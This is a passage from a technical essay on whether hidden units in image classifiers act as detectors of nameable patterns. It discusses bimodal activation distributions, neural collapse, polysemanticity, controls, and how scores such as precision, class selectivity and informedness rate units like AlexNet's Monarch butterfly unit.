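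Some of the smallest bands hold only six questions, so some of their definite features may also be due to chance. Suppose a researcher picks six inputs at random, each made of 21 independent binary digits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability that any two given digits are equal in all six inputs, or opposite in all six, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Since 21 digits form 210 pairs, about seven pairs would count as definite features by chance. The digits in the family network are not independent, so the true number will differ, but a small band still needs to be compared with random groups of the same size. Chance is not a realistic explanation for the bands of 192 arguments in the logic network.

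### How much the activation function and the inputs contribute

Dawson and Medler report that Berkeley and colleagues did not find banding typical of standard networks, whose hidden units had a logistic activation function (a sigmoid). The Gaussian function therefore seems to matter. One reason is that it can create peaks that are absent from the pre-activations. Suppose that the activation is y = exp(−x²/(2b²)), where b is the width of the bell, and that the pre-activation x follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The density of y is then proportional to

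exp( (x²/2) × (1/b² − 1/σ²) ) / |x|

This density grows without limit as x approaches zero, where y approaches 1. If σ is larger than b, it also does so as x moves far from zero, where y approaches 0. The activations then have two peaks, one at each end of their range, although the pre-activations have only one. With σ twice as large as b, about 28 per cent of activations are below 0.1 and 18 per cent are above 0.9, but only 6 per cent lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Gunay notes that researchers can draw the same density plots from a unit's net input (its pre-activation). For a value unit, such a plot would show whether the gaps were already there before the bell curve was applied.

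A value unit can also detect patterns that no single sigmoid or ReLU unit can. For example, a unit with weights of +w and −w on two binary digits has a weighted sum of 0 when the digits match and +w or −w when they differ. A bell-shaped activation function centred on 0 gives a high activation when they match and a low one when they differ, so the unit detects whether the digits match. The output of a sigmoid or ReLU unit never falls as its weighted sum rises, so its activation for matching digits would lie between its activations for the two kinds of mismatch, or equal one of them. Many of the features in the logic network are matches of this kind, such as the same letter appearing in the first premise and the conclusion.

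Binary inputs make bands more likely with any activation function. Two of the 14 input digits encode the connective, as 01, 11 or 10. If a unit has large weights on those two digits and small weights on the rest, its weighted sum stays close to one of three values, so its activations form up to three narrow groups. A photograph given to AlexNet consists of about 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the weighted sums are practically continuous. Any gap in a unit's distribution must come from the content of the photographs or from what the network does with it. The bands in value-unit networks are therefore weak evidence about image classifiers.

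Bowers and colleagues studied recurrent networks, in which hidden units feed their activity back into the network at the next step. Some units separated one letter or word completely from all others. According to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), networks learn such localist codes when their training requires them to activate several items at the same time.

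A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose four units represent the letter A as 1100, B as 0011, C as 1010 and D as 0101. Each letter has its own code, but A and B together produce 1111, and so do C and D. With one unit per letter, the two pairs remain distinct. An ImageNet classifier has to give each photograph only one label, so its training does not obviously create the same pressure.

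Complete separation also does not guarantee two modes. If a unit's activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the letter produced exactly the activations above 0.9, the separation would be complete but the density would have no dip.

### Fifteen units of GoogLeNet

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, plots the activation distributions of 15 random units in an ImageNet classifier. The plots show one mode that tapers off smoothly. The paper uses them to defend an experiment in which people studied the images that activated a unit most strongly, then predicted which of two other images activated it more. People did worse when the two images came from less extreme parts of the distribution, such as the 95th percentile. This harder task would be unfair if the strongest images formed a small peak of their own,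 because they might then show a different pattern from the test images. Since the plots showed only one mode, the researchers expected a unit to behave similarly for both sets of images.

A sample of 15 units from roughly 7,000 cannot rule out that a large minority have two modes. If each unit had the same chance of selection and 18 per cent of them (about 1,260) had two modes, the sample would contain none of these about one time in twenty. If 5 per cent had two modes, it would contain none 46 per cent of the time. Ruling out a share above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would require a sample of about 300 units, all with one mode.

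Zimmermann and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over its feature map, which can hide a small pattern, as in the earlier wheel example. These plots are therefore among the least likely to show a second peak. They also show units from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder versions of the experiment used two ResNet-50-type networks, one of them trained on a much larger dataset.

For each unit, the researchers drew the strongest images from the 180 with the highest activations in the ImageNet training set, or about 0.014 per cent of its 1.3 million images. A separate group that small would be invisible in an ordinary density plot, so the plots cannot show whether the most extreme images form one. They do make it unlikely that these 15 units had a second peak containing, say, a tenth of all images.

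None of the studies described here counts how many units in a whole image classifier have two modes. A researcher could do this by applying a mode test to each unit's pre-activations, but would need a significance level stricter than 5 per cent. At that level, a well-calibrated test on 7,000 units would find more than one mode in about 350 of them even if every unit had only one.

### Distributions for each class

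Plotting a unit's activations separately for each class gives some idea of what a combined curve contains. Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) did this for small classifiers in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, using only training images that the network classified correctly. They wanted to detect unreliable predictions by comparing a new image's activations with the usual values for the predicted class.

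Their main example is a network trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. In a fully connected layer of 128 ReLU units, one unit had a wide range of activations for the ninth class but stayed very close to zero for four others. Another was effectively inactive for six of the ten classes. The researchers counted how many classes activated each unit at least once. In this layer and the one before it, a large majority of units responded to three classes or fewer.

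The plots cannot show whether this selectivity produces two modes. Meegahapola and colleagues drew box plots, which show the median, quartiles and range, and two groups of activations can produce the same box as one broad group. A unit that is silent for six classes out of ten has at least about 60 per cent zeros, but the remaining values may or may not form a second peak. They also report that the distributions within a class were usually not Gaussian, so fitting one Gaussian to each class and adding the curves would not show whether there are two modes either.

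The number of classes also affects whether a distribution is bimodal. In the earlier example with two Gaussians four standard deviations apart, the rarer group had to make up at least 1.35 per cent of the images to form a mode. Each digit makes up about 10 per cent of MNIST, but each class makes up only about 0.1 per cent of ImageNet, so a unit that separated one class from the rest this well would have two modes on MNIST and one on ImageNet. The box plots also don't show which pattern a unit detects. A unit that responds to three digits might be detecting a stroke that they share, or three unrelated shapes.

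### Networks designed to have two states

Some researchers have made hidden units nearly binary on purpose, mainly to save memory and computation. Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, replaced ReLU with a function that has both a floor and a ceiling:

f(x) = min(max(kx + 0.5, 0), 1)

With a slope k of 1, pre-activations below −0.5 give 0, those above 0.5 give 1, and those in between give intermediate values. With a slope of 10, only pre-activations between −0.05 and 0.05 give intermediate values. Training adjusts each channel's slope and includes a term that favors steeper slopes, so more and more activations end up at 0 or 1. After training, the researchers replaced the function with a step that outputs only 0 or 1.

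Doing this in the last hidden layer of AlexNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 56.1 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Doing it in every hidden layer gave an accuracy of 43.3 per cent, compared with 55.1 per cent for a similar ordinary network.

Wu and colleagues also reduced the activations of ordinary ReLU networks to two values, one for zero and one for positive. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, this lowered accuracy only from 56.7 to 53.7 per cent, so most of the information the output layer uses from these units is whether each one is active. This result is not evidence that the activations are bimodal, because a cut at zero produces two values even from a distribution with a single peak. Graded values mattered more when they cut every layer of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 75.4 to 18.2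 per cent, and retraining the network layer by layer raised it only to 45.5 per cent.

To find out what the two states meant, Wu and colleagues calculated how often images of each ImageNet class switched on each of the 4,096 units in the binary version of AlexNet's last hidden layer. Some units were on for every image of certain classes, off for every image of others, and on for only some images of the rest. One unit separated animals from artefacts, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. They also found units whose classes had no obvious connection.

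They then divided photographs into segments and removed segments until the unit's output flipped, which left the part of the image that mattered most to the unit. In some cases this was a dog, another animal or a car wheel, and in others a texture or a simple shape. One unit that they labelled "wings" responded to butterflies and geese, but also to wing-like parts of mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. These examples show that some on and off states match nameable patterns, but they cover only seven of the 4,096 units, so they give no estimate of how many units have states that match such patterns.

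In this layer, 42 per cent of the outputs were 1. That share fits a broad division, such as animals and artefacts, better than the presence of one particular object. The off state can also be informative, because dog faces switched some units on and others off. A unit that separates dogs from birds, fish and reptiles resembles the sentiment unit in the text model, because its two states correspond to two kinds of content.

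Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, used a smooth function for the same purpose:

f(x) = σ(a₁ tanh(a₀x))

Here σ is the sigmoid, and tanh is a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With a₀ = 1.5 and a₁ = 12, a pre-activation of 0.1 gives an activation of 0.86, and one of 0.2 gives 0.97. If pre-activations follow N(0, 1), about 84 per cent of activations lie within 0.03 of either 0 or 1. The function itself produces the two modes, so activations can be bimodal even if the images do not fall into two groups. Park and colleagues used this function in the last layer before the output and again replaced it with a step function after training. A WideResNet classifier reached 96.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with this change and 95.7 per cent without it.

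Training with this function made the two states follow the classes more closely. Park and colleagues measured the share of deer photographs that switched on each unit in that WideResNet, and most shares were close to either 0 or 100 per cent. They then converted the activations of an ordinary WideResNet to zeros and ones, using a threshold for each unit that gave the same overall proportion of ones. The shares were much less concentrated near 0 and 100 per cent in that network, so binary outputs alone do not explain the result.

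To name the states, they gave a language model the names of the classes that switched a unit on and of those that did not, and asked what distinguished the two groups. Their example uses a classifier for 200 bird species and the five units that mattered most for Bewick's wren. The language model described one unit as separating aquatic from land birds, and the others as separating types of bill, habitats, ways of catching food, and yellow plumage from other plumage.

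Park and colleagues say that the description of the first unit fits sample photographs well, although the language model saw only species names. But a language model can probably find some difference between almost any two lists of birds. A stronger test would compare its descriptions with those it gives for random lists, and check whether the descriptions predict the unit's output on new photographs. It is also doubtful that the unit detects how birds catch food, because few still photographs show this directly. The unit might be responding to the shape of the bill or to the background.

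Park and colleagues want each binary unit to indicate whether a concept is present or absent. But four of these five units have a named category for each output, such as open grassland and dense shrubland. In the fifth, an output of 0 corresponds to yellow plumage, so the unit is off when the pattern is present.

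## What can produce two peaks other than one pattern being present or absent

Even if the invented wheel unit's two humps appear at every reasonable bandwidth and a dip test rejects a single mode, they could have a cause other than wheels being present or absent. A hump can contain more than one kind of image, or each hump can contain a single kind, with the two kinds differing mainly in something other than wheels.

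### Two collections in one dataset

Researchers sometimes build a test set by joining two collections, which can itself produce two peaks. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 photographs show streets and the other 5,000 show an online shop's goods against a white background. Almost any unit sensitive to brightness, sharpness or background texture will give different values for the two collections. If activations follow N(4, 1) for the streets and N(0, 1) for the goods, the combined density has two modes. Most of the streets contain wheels and most of the goods do not, so the unit will look like a wheel detector to a researcher who hopes to find one.

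Plotting each collection separately reveals the mistake. A wheel detector should still separate street photographs with wheels from those without, and it should put the shop's bicycles in the upper peak. If the source of the photographs is the cause, each collection has a single peak, and the bicycles stay in the lower peak with the teapots.

### Context that accompanies the pattern

Objects tend to appear in particular surroundings, and a unit may respond to the surroundings. Suppose a unit responds to water, with or without a boat on it, and the photographs divide as follows:

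| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 800 | 200 |
| No water | 20 | 8,980 |

The upper mode holds the 1,000 water photographs, and 80 per cent of them show boats. If the unit were used as a boat detector, it would find 800 of the 820 photographs with boats. Only the 220 photographs of empty water or of boats on land can show that it responds to water rather than boats. A researcher can collect more of both kinds, such as lakes without boats and boats on trailers. High activations for the lakes and low ones for the trailers would confirm that the unit responds to water. Intermediate values for both would suggest that boats and water each contribute.

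*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in the ImageNet classifier Inception V3 that responds most strongly to underwater scenes. Some of these scenes include scuba divers, and others show only coral and the like. Anyone who happened to see only the images with divers would name the unit after the divers.

### An opposite pattern in the lower mode

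Weights can be negative, so a pattern can lower a unit's pre-activation as well as raise it. Suppose fur adds 3 to a unit's pre-activation, feathers subtract 3, and everything else in the photograph adds N(0, 1) noise. In a set with 4,800 furry animals, 4,800 birds and 400 photographs of neither, the modes lie at about 3 and −3. The birds produce the lower mode because they have feathers, not just because they lack fur. The photographs of neither lie mostly in the valley between the modes and are too few to form a third peak.

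A researcher can find out what "absent" looks like for such a unit by running landscapes or plain grey images through the network and checking whether they fall in the lower mode or between the two modes. Looking at the images with the lowest pre-activations also helps. This is impossible after a ReLU, because the birds and about half of the photographs with neither pattern all have an activation of zero.

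Some of the binary units that Wu and colleagues trained come close to this case. These units were always on for certain classes and always off for others, and Wu and colleagues point out that one such unit is enough to separate the two sets of classes. If its two outputs are shifted to be equally far from zero, the output layer can give it a weight of 1 for the "on" classes, −1 for the "off" classes and 0 for the rest. The off state then counts as evidence for some classes, just as the on state does for others.

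Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, produced lower modes of this kind in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Just before the output layer they added a layer with no activation function, and they trained the network to minimise

L = cross-entropy + γ‖z‖²

where z is the list of activations in the added layer. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain labels, and reducing it requires the classes to stay apart. The other term pulls every activation towards zero. With a large γ, each unit ended up near one of two values, equally far on either side of zero, and each peak could hold several classes.

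In a layer without an activation function, it is arbitrary which peak is "high". Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged but mirrors the unit's distribution, so the images in the upper peak move to the lower one.

### The classifier's own labels

Training a classifier tends to push images with the same label together, and this alone can give a unit two modes. The effect is strongest in the last hidden layer, which feeds the output layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this terminal phase, the last-layer activations of the training images in each class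 gathered around a single point, the class mean. The class means also moved as far apart as they could. Measured from their common centre, they became equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached

−1 / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse.

With ten classes, the cosine between class means, measured from the centre, is −0.11. With two it is −1, so the class means lie in exactly opposite directions. If the classes are equally large, a unit's average activation is then m + d for one class and m − d for the other, where m is its overall mean. If d = 0.3 and the standard deviation within each class is 1, the class means are only 0.6 standard deviations apart, and two equal Gaussian groups must be more than 2 apart to produce two peaks. If further training reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the same class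 means are 6 standard deviations apart and there are two clear peaks. Any unit whose d is not zero can become bimodal in this way, simply because there are two classes.

With more than two classes, a unit under complete collapse can take up to one value per class. In the simplest arrangement for ten classes, each class has its own unit, which takes the value 0.95 for that class and −0.11 for the other nine. That gives two peaks, with a tenth of the images in the upper one. But rotating all the class means together preserves the angles between them, and in most orientations a unit's ten values are spread out. Neural collapse therefore predicts two modes for units in a two-class network, but not in general for units in a 1,000-class classifier.

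In ReLU networks, the labels can also determine which images give zeros. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets. Late in training, between 24 and 56 per cent of last-layer units, depending on the dataset, were silent for a typical class, meaning that their activation was zero for every training image in that class. Most of these units were active for some other class. On the three datasets with ten classes, 51 to 79 per cent of the units were silent for at least one class but not for all, and on CIFAR-100, 4,095 of the 4,096 were. An image's class therefore partly determines whether such a unit's activation falls in the spike at zero or among the positive values.

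Collapse doesn't require images with the same label to share a pattern, the way photographs labelled "dog" do. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports training networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. The wider networks memorised the labels, and their last-layer activations collapsed around the means of the ten random classes. With two random classes, the same process could give a unit two clearly separated modes, each containing a random half of the photographs. If a tenth of all the photographs contained wheels, about a tenth of those in each mode would too.

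Neural collapse is a limited explanation because it describes training images and occurs mainly in the last layers. A network can collapse on its training images and still mislabel new ones. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes earlier measurements of which units in a ReLU network are active for each training image. In shallow layers, nearly every image had its own combination of active units, while in deeper layers most images of a class shared one. *Feature Collapse* (2023) distinguishes neural collapse from the process by which a network learns good local features, and a wheel unit in a middle layer would depend on that process.

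Ordinary training may not go that far even near the output. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli divided each image's distance from the nearest other class mean by its distance from its own class mean. This ratio averaged 299 on CIFAR-10 and 195 on CIFAR-100 when they trained with an extra penalty, but only 3.1 and 1.5 when they trained the same network without it. The ordinary WideResNet that Park and colleagues used for comparison also had many units whose state varied among images of the same class.

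Suppose a network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes has a unit that looks like a sky detector. A researcher can test whether the indoor/outdoor label explains the unit's two modes by using new photographs of outdoor scenes without sky, such as a forest floor, and indoor scenes with sky, such as a room with a large window. If the forest floor produces an activation in the upper mode and the room produces one in the lower mode, the unit follows the label.

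### Several patterns in the upper mode

A unit that responds to two patterns can have the same two-peaked activation density as a unit that detects only one. For example, if 500 photographs of peacocks and 500 of vans in a set of 10,000 give activations that follow N(6, 1), and the rest follow N(0, 1), the density is identical to that of a unit that detects a single pattern in 1,000 photographs. No choice of bandwidth or mode test can distinguish the two units, because these methods use only the activation values. If the activations for vans followed N(9, 1) instead, a third peak would distinguish them, but the two patterns need not produce different activation levels.

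O'Mahony and colleagues studied one Inception V3 unit that responded most strongly to peacocks and vans, and another that responded to rolls of toilet paper and the faces of one breed of dog. To find such polysemantic units, they recorded the activations of a late layer with 2,048 units on 130 photographs from each ImageNet class and averaged each feature map to a single number. For a given unit, they took the 100 photographs with the highest values and compared them by their activations across the whole layer. They then used a clustering method to merge the most similar photographs into groups until the remaining groups were further apart than a set threshold. After removing outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs, they averaged the activations in each group to get a "concept vector", a weighted combination of units that should respond to that group only.

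For unit 35, the grouping produced one group of apples and one of sports scenes, while three photographs of net-like patterns were too few to count. Only 52 of the unit's 100 strongest images remained, so apples and sports scenes account for about half of even these. A unit that responded to elliptical shapes produced a single group. Most of the units analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree.

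They also tested the concept vectors on eight people, three of them experts in the field. The participants always found the intruder among images for one concept, and they agreed with the proposed names 97 per cent of the time. The groups are therefore coherent, at least for the first eight units, the only ones tested this way. But 100 photographs are less than a thousandth of the set, so a unit's whole upper mode may not divide as neatly. The number of groups also depends on the threshold. The underwater unit gave two groups, divers and general scenes, at a threshold of 15 but only one above 17.

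### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Comparing photographs by the activations of a whole layer also captures things that the unit ignores. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the unit's activation. Suppose three lower units contribute 5, 0 and 1 for a photograph of a dog, and 0, 5 and 1 for a photograph of a maze. The activation is 6 in both cases, but most of it comes from a different lower unit.

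PURE calculates the contribution of lower unit i to unit k as

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

which is the lower unit's activation times the rate at which unit k's activation changes with it. The method does this for the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly, sorts the resulting lists of contributions into two groups, and treats each group as a "virtual" unit. A new image belongs to whichever group has the closer average.

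Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the last hidden layer of three ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet. It separated one unit's images into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. The researchers then cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and measured how similar the crops looked using CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on activations, as in O'Mahony and colleagues' method, whether there were two, three, four or five groups. This is because the layer's activations can also reflect objects that don't matter to the unit. For example, one unit detected vegetation on the horizon, but aeroplanes and boats in some of its photographs changed the layer's activations, so photographs with the same kind of vegetation could have different activations.

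The grouping step always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so splitting a unit in two is not evidence that it is polysemantic. The step would also split the units for lines and for coral-like structure that Dreyer and colleagues present as having one pattern each. The evidence is how far apart the groups are compared with the distances within them. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace a polysemantic channel with several channels, each active for only one of the original channel's concepts.

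### An index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to put a number on how polysemantic a unit is. They took the 50 image patches that activate each ResNet-50 channel most strongly, converted them with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five groups. They then calculated three scores:

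- S is high if the groups are compact and far apart.
- Q is high if the groups match the class labels of the images.
- D is high if, for each group, one phrase from a list of 1,602 fits much better than the next best.

They compared each score with 20 values from randomised data and converted it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so a unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. The median index for channels in the network's last block was above the 75th percentile for the block before. The results table gives a randomly chosen channel from the last block a 98.7 per cent chance of scoring higher than randomised data, but the text once gives the figure as 59.9 per cent.

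Two of the scores have problems. For S, the randomised data are the same points after a random rotation. A rotation preserves every distance between points, so the groups stay just as compact and far apart. The procedure Gupta and Kumar describe therefore cannot produce the perfect separation from chance that they report for S. For D, the formula doesn't require the groups to have different names, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would score well. The rankings are also unstable. The ranking based on 40 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with the one based on 50, and when they changed the model that processes the phrases, the new D scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the old ones.

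The patch interventions are more direct. For ten high-scoring channels, Gupta and Kumar replaced the image patch that activated the channel most. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range, while a patch that suited an unrelated channel lowered it. This is good evidence that the content of the patch matters. However, a patch from the channel's other group also lowered the activation. If the channel responded strongly to both patterns, either should keep the activation high. The new patch may have clashed with its surroundings, or the second pattern may be a weaker trigger than the grouping suggests. The ten channels were also chosen for their high scores, so the results are weak evidence about the rest.

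### Superposition and the size of the network

Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemantic units. In the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, suppose one feature points along a unit's axis. The five features then change the unit's value by 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, and its value is zero when all five are absent. Superposition can therefore put several patterns that raise a unit's value in the upper mode and others that lower it in the lower mode.

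A shortage of units is one possible cause. Gupta and Kumar mention unrelated causes, including noise during training and penalties that favour small values. A list of peacocks and vans doesn't show which of these causes produced the mix.

If a shortage of units is the cause, we might expect larger networks to have purer ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that this holds for some units but not others. They studied transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, rather than convolutional networks. The vision models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters. They ran the same 50,000 generated images through pairs of models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units that are each other's closest match by correlation.

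The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many matches, so matched units make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most activated a unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As the image models grew, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for more of the matched units and fewer of the others. GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect. When predicting which of ten new images would activate a unit, it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

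They propose that features compete for a limited number of units. The most useful features get a unit largely to themselves, and the rest share. If the usefulness of the feature with rank r falls as r^(−β), the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of units. The measured powers correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. In this model, a feature counts as isolated only if it contributes more to some unit's variance than everything else does, so a unit shared equally by peacocks and vans would not make either feature isolated. The DINOv3 family of models did not show the trend.

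Dravid and colleagues also measured selectivity by the excess kurtosis of a unit's pre-activations. It rose with scale for the matched units and stayed near zero or fell slightly for the others. A high value usually means that a few images have extreme activations. For the earlier mixture of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), excess kurtosis is 1.8 when 1 per cent of images have the pattern, although the distribution has only one mode. When half the images have the pattern, the distribution has two clear modes and excess kurtosis is −1.3. A unit with two equal peaks therefore looks less selective by this measure than one with a single peak and a long tail. Like any statistic of the activation values, excess kurtosis also cannot show whether the images in the tail share one pattern or contain several different ones.

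Whether a unit responds to one pattern or several can also depend on how narrowly a person defines the categories. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. It has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if each species is its own category.

### Controls

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how much of the bimodality comes from the images and the architecture. Its units do not match the trained network's units one to one, so the comparison has to cover a whole layer. If 60 of 512 units have two modes after training and 55 did before, training has added little. The same comparison is needed for silent units, because in Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto's networks, 14 to 21 per cent of last-layer units were already silent for a typical class before training.

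Random labels can test whether training on labels, rather than a shared visual pattern, produced the two peaks. The more thorough test trains a second network on randomly labelled images and counts its bimodal units. If these are as common in its last layer as in the normal network's, two modes in that layer are not evidence of a visual pattern. The count should cover both the training images and new ones, since a network that has memorised random labels would not be expected to separate new images by them. A simpler test keeps the original network and shuffles the class labels of its recorded activations many times. This shows how closely the two modes would follow the classes by chance, but not whether the labels or a shared pattern caused the match.

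A second dataset helps most if it breaks the associations in the first, for example by showing boats on land and bicycles against white backgrounds. Comparing activations for images with and without the pattern is better than counting peaks, because the number of peaks depends on how common the pattern is in each dataset. Findings about units can stay fairly stable when the images change. Dravid and colleagues matched units between two vision models using generated images, then again using real photographs. The two sets of matched units had an overlap of about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets.

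The simplest control is to look at random images from each mode, preferably without knowing which mode they came from. The images that activate a unit most strongly are a biased sample, and looking at only a few of them can make the unit seem to respond to fewer patterns than it does. In Dravid and colleagues' study, the share of units that GPT-5.4 judged to have a single feature fell as they increased the number of images from 2 to 50. If a second pattern makes up a tenth of the upper mode, the chance that it is absent from a random sample of that mode is 12 per cent with 20 images and 0.5 per cent with 50.

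The lower mode needs a larger sample because it usually holds far more images. Suppose it has 9,000 photographs, 3 per cent of them with wheels, while all 1,000 in the upper mode have wheels. The unit misses 270 of the 1,270 photographs with wheels, or about one in five. Yet a random sample of 50 photographs from the lower mode would contain no wheels 22 per cent of the time.

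## Hits and false alarms when a unit is treated as an object detector

Measuring how many wheels a unit misses requires knowing which photographs show wheels. ImageNet gives each photograph only one of 1,000 class labels, so a photograph labelled "streetcar" has no record of its wheels. The easiest way to test the third premise, that a nameable pattern separates high activations from low ones, is therefore to use a whole class, such as "Monarch butterfly", as the pattern. Recall is then the share of Monarch photographs that activate the unit above a threshold, and precision is the share of all photographs above that threshold that have the Monarch label.

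Researchers who tried to identify detectors in this way came to opposite conclusions about very similar networks, partly because they scored the units differently.

### Five scores for the same unit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two AlexNet-type networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, kept only the region that drove the unit, and asked online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark those that did not fit. The unit's precision was the share that fit, so 50 lamps out of 60 would give 83 per cent. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent.

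Gale and colleagues replaced the workers' answers with ImageNet's labels. Their version of precision is the share of the 60 strongest images that belong to the most common class among them. They compared it with several other scores, including their strict localist test, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any other image does, and these three:

- **Recall at perfect precision.** This is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image from other classes does. A localist unit scores 100 per cent.
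- **Class selectivity.** The full name is class-conditional mean activity selectivity, and the formula is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class and μ₂ is its mean for all other images.
- **Maximum informedness.** This is the highest value that recall minus the false positive rate reaches at any threshold.

Class selectivity comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which examined whether selective units matter more to a network. The score is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally on average, and 1 if only one class activates it. This range assumes that activations are never negative, so the score can exceed 1 for pre-activations.

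Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that performs at chance. Powers (2020) recommends it in *Evaluation* because, unlike precision, it does not depend on how common the class is.

A hypothetical set of 10 lemon images and 990 other images shows how much the scores can differ. Precision is calculated here over the five images that activate the unit most strongly, instead of the top 60.

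| Activations | Localist | Precision in top 5 | Class selectivity | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lemons 10, others 0 | yes | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| B: lemons 10, others 9 | yes | 100% | 0.05 | 100% | 1.00 |
| C: five lemons 10, five lemons 0, 100 others 5, the rest 0 | no | 100% | 0.82 | 50% | 0.50 |
| D: lemons 8, 50 others 10, the rest 0 | no | 0% | 0.88 | 0% | 0.95 |

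Unit B separates lemons from other images as well as unit A does, but its class selectivity is close to zero because its mean activations for the two groups are close together. Unit C has perfect precision among the images that activate it most strongly, but it misses half the lemons. Unit D has almost perfect informedness, since at a threshold of 7 it detects every lemon and only 5 per cent of the other images. But that 5 per cent is about 50 of the 990 other images, so five out of six images above the threshold are not lemons.

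### What the scores gave for AlexNet

Gale and colleagues applied these scores to AlexNet's activations for the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Besides the 233 convolutional units, their random sample had 2,738 units from the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the second (fc7), and none was localist for any class.

In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 90 per cent, while 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9. Unit fc7.255 had a precision of 97 per cent for Monarch butterflies and a class selectivity of 0.90. Its recall at perfect precision was only 8 per cent, which no other unit exceeded. At least one image of something else therefore activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch images did.

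A unit could also score high on class selectivity and low on precision. The unit with the highest class selectivity in fc6, 0.93, had a precision of 1 per cent among its top 100 images, so almost none of those images came from any one class. Many units in these layers output zero for most images, so the mean for images outside a given class is very small, and a moderate mean for that class is enough to give a high score. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so each class had a mean more than nine times that of the remaining images. The score for a unit's best class therefore doesn't show that the unit responds strongly only to that class.

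Maximum informedness correlated only weakly with precision (0.15) and class selectivity (0.14), so ranking the same units by maximum informedness or by either of the other two scores could produce nearly unrelated lists.

Recall at perfect precision has the opposite problem, because even units that training assigns to a class do badly on it. In an earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), Gale, Blything and colleagues also scored AlexNet's output layer. Before the softmax, output units averaged about 5 per cent, compared with less than 0.25 per cent for units in each hidden layer. The output unit for goldfinches, one of the best, reached 8.4 per cent before the softmax, about the same as fc7.255, and 95.2 per cent after it.

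The softmax makes such a difference because AlexNet labels a photograph by comparing the 1,000 output units with one another. The goldfinch unit only has to be more active than the other 999 on a photograph of a goldfinch, even if it is more active still on some photographs of other birds. A hidden unit whose activations overlap in this way might therefore be as good a detector as some output units are before the softmax.

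### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 is the clearest case of a unit that looks like a class detector by some scores but not others. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent, and its class selectivity was 0.92. It counts as a Monarch butterfly detector by the 75 per cent standard.

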